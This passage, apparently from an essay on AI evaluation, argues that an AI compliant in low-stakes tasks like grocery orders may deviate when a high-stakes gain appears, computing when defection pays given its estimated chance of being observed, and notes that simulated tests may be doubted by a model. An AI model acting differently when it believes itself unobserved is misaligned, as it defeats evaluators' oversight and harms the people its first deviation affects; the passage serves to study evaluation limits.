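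An AI that complies on small matters may deviate when the stakes are higher. If a rare opportunity offers a gain of 1,000 and the loss is still 9, the AI will take it unless it puts the chance of observation at 99.1% or more. Reviewing a sample of grocery orders would not reveal this, and the first deviation might do serious harm before anyone could respond.

Evaluators can't safely offer such opportunities for real. UK AISI has tightened its security since the July incident and ran the replays entirely in simulation, where a model has more reason to doubt that anything is real. Using real consequences to gather evidence is therefore most practical for choices like the grocery orders, where a mistake does little harm.
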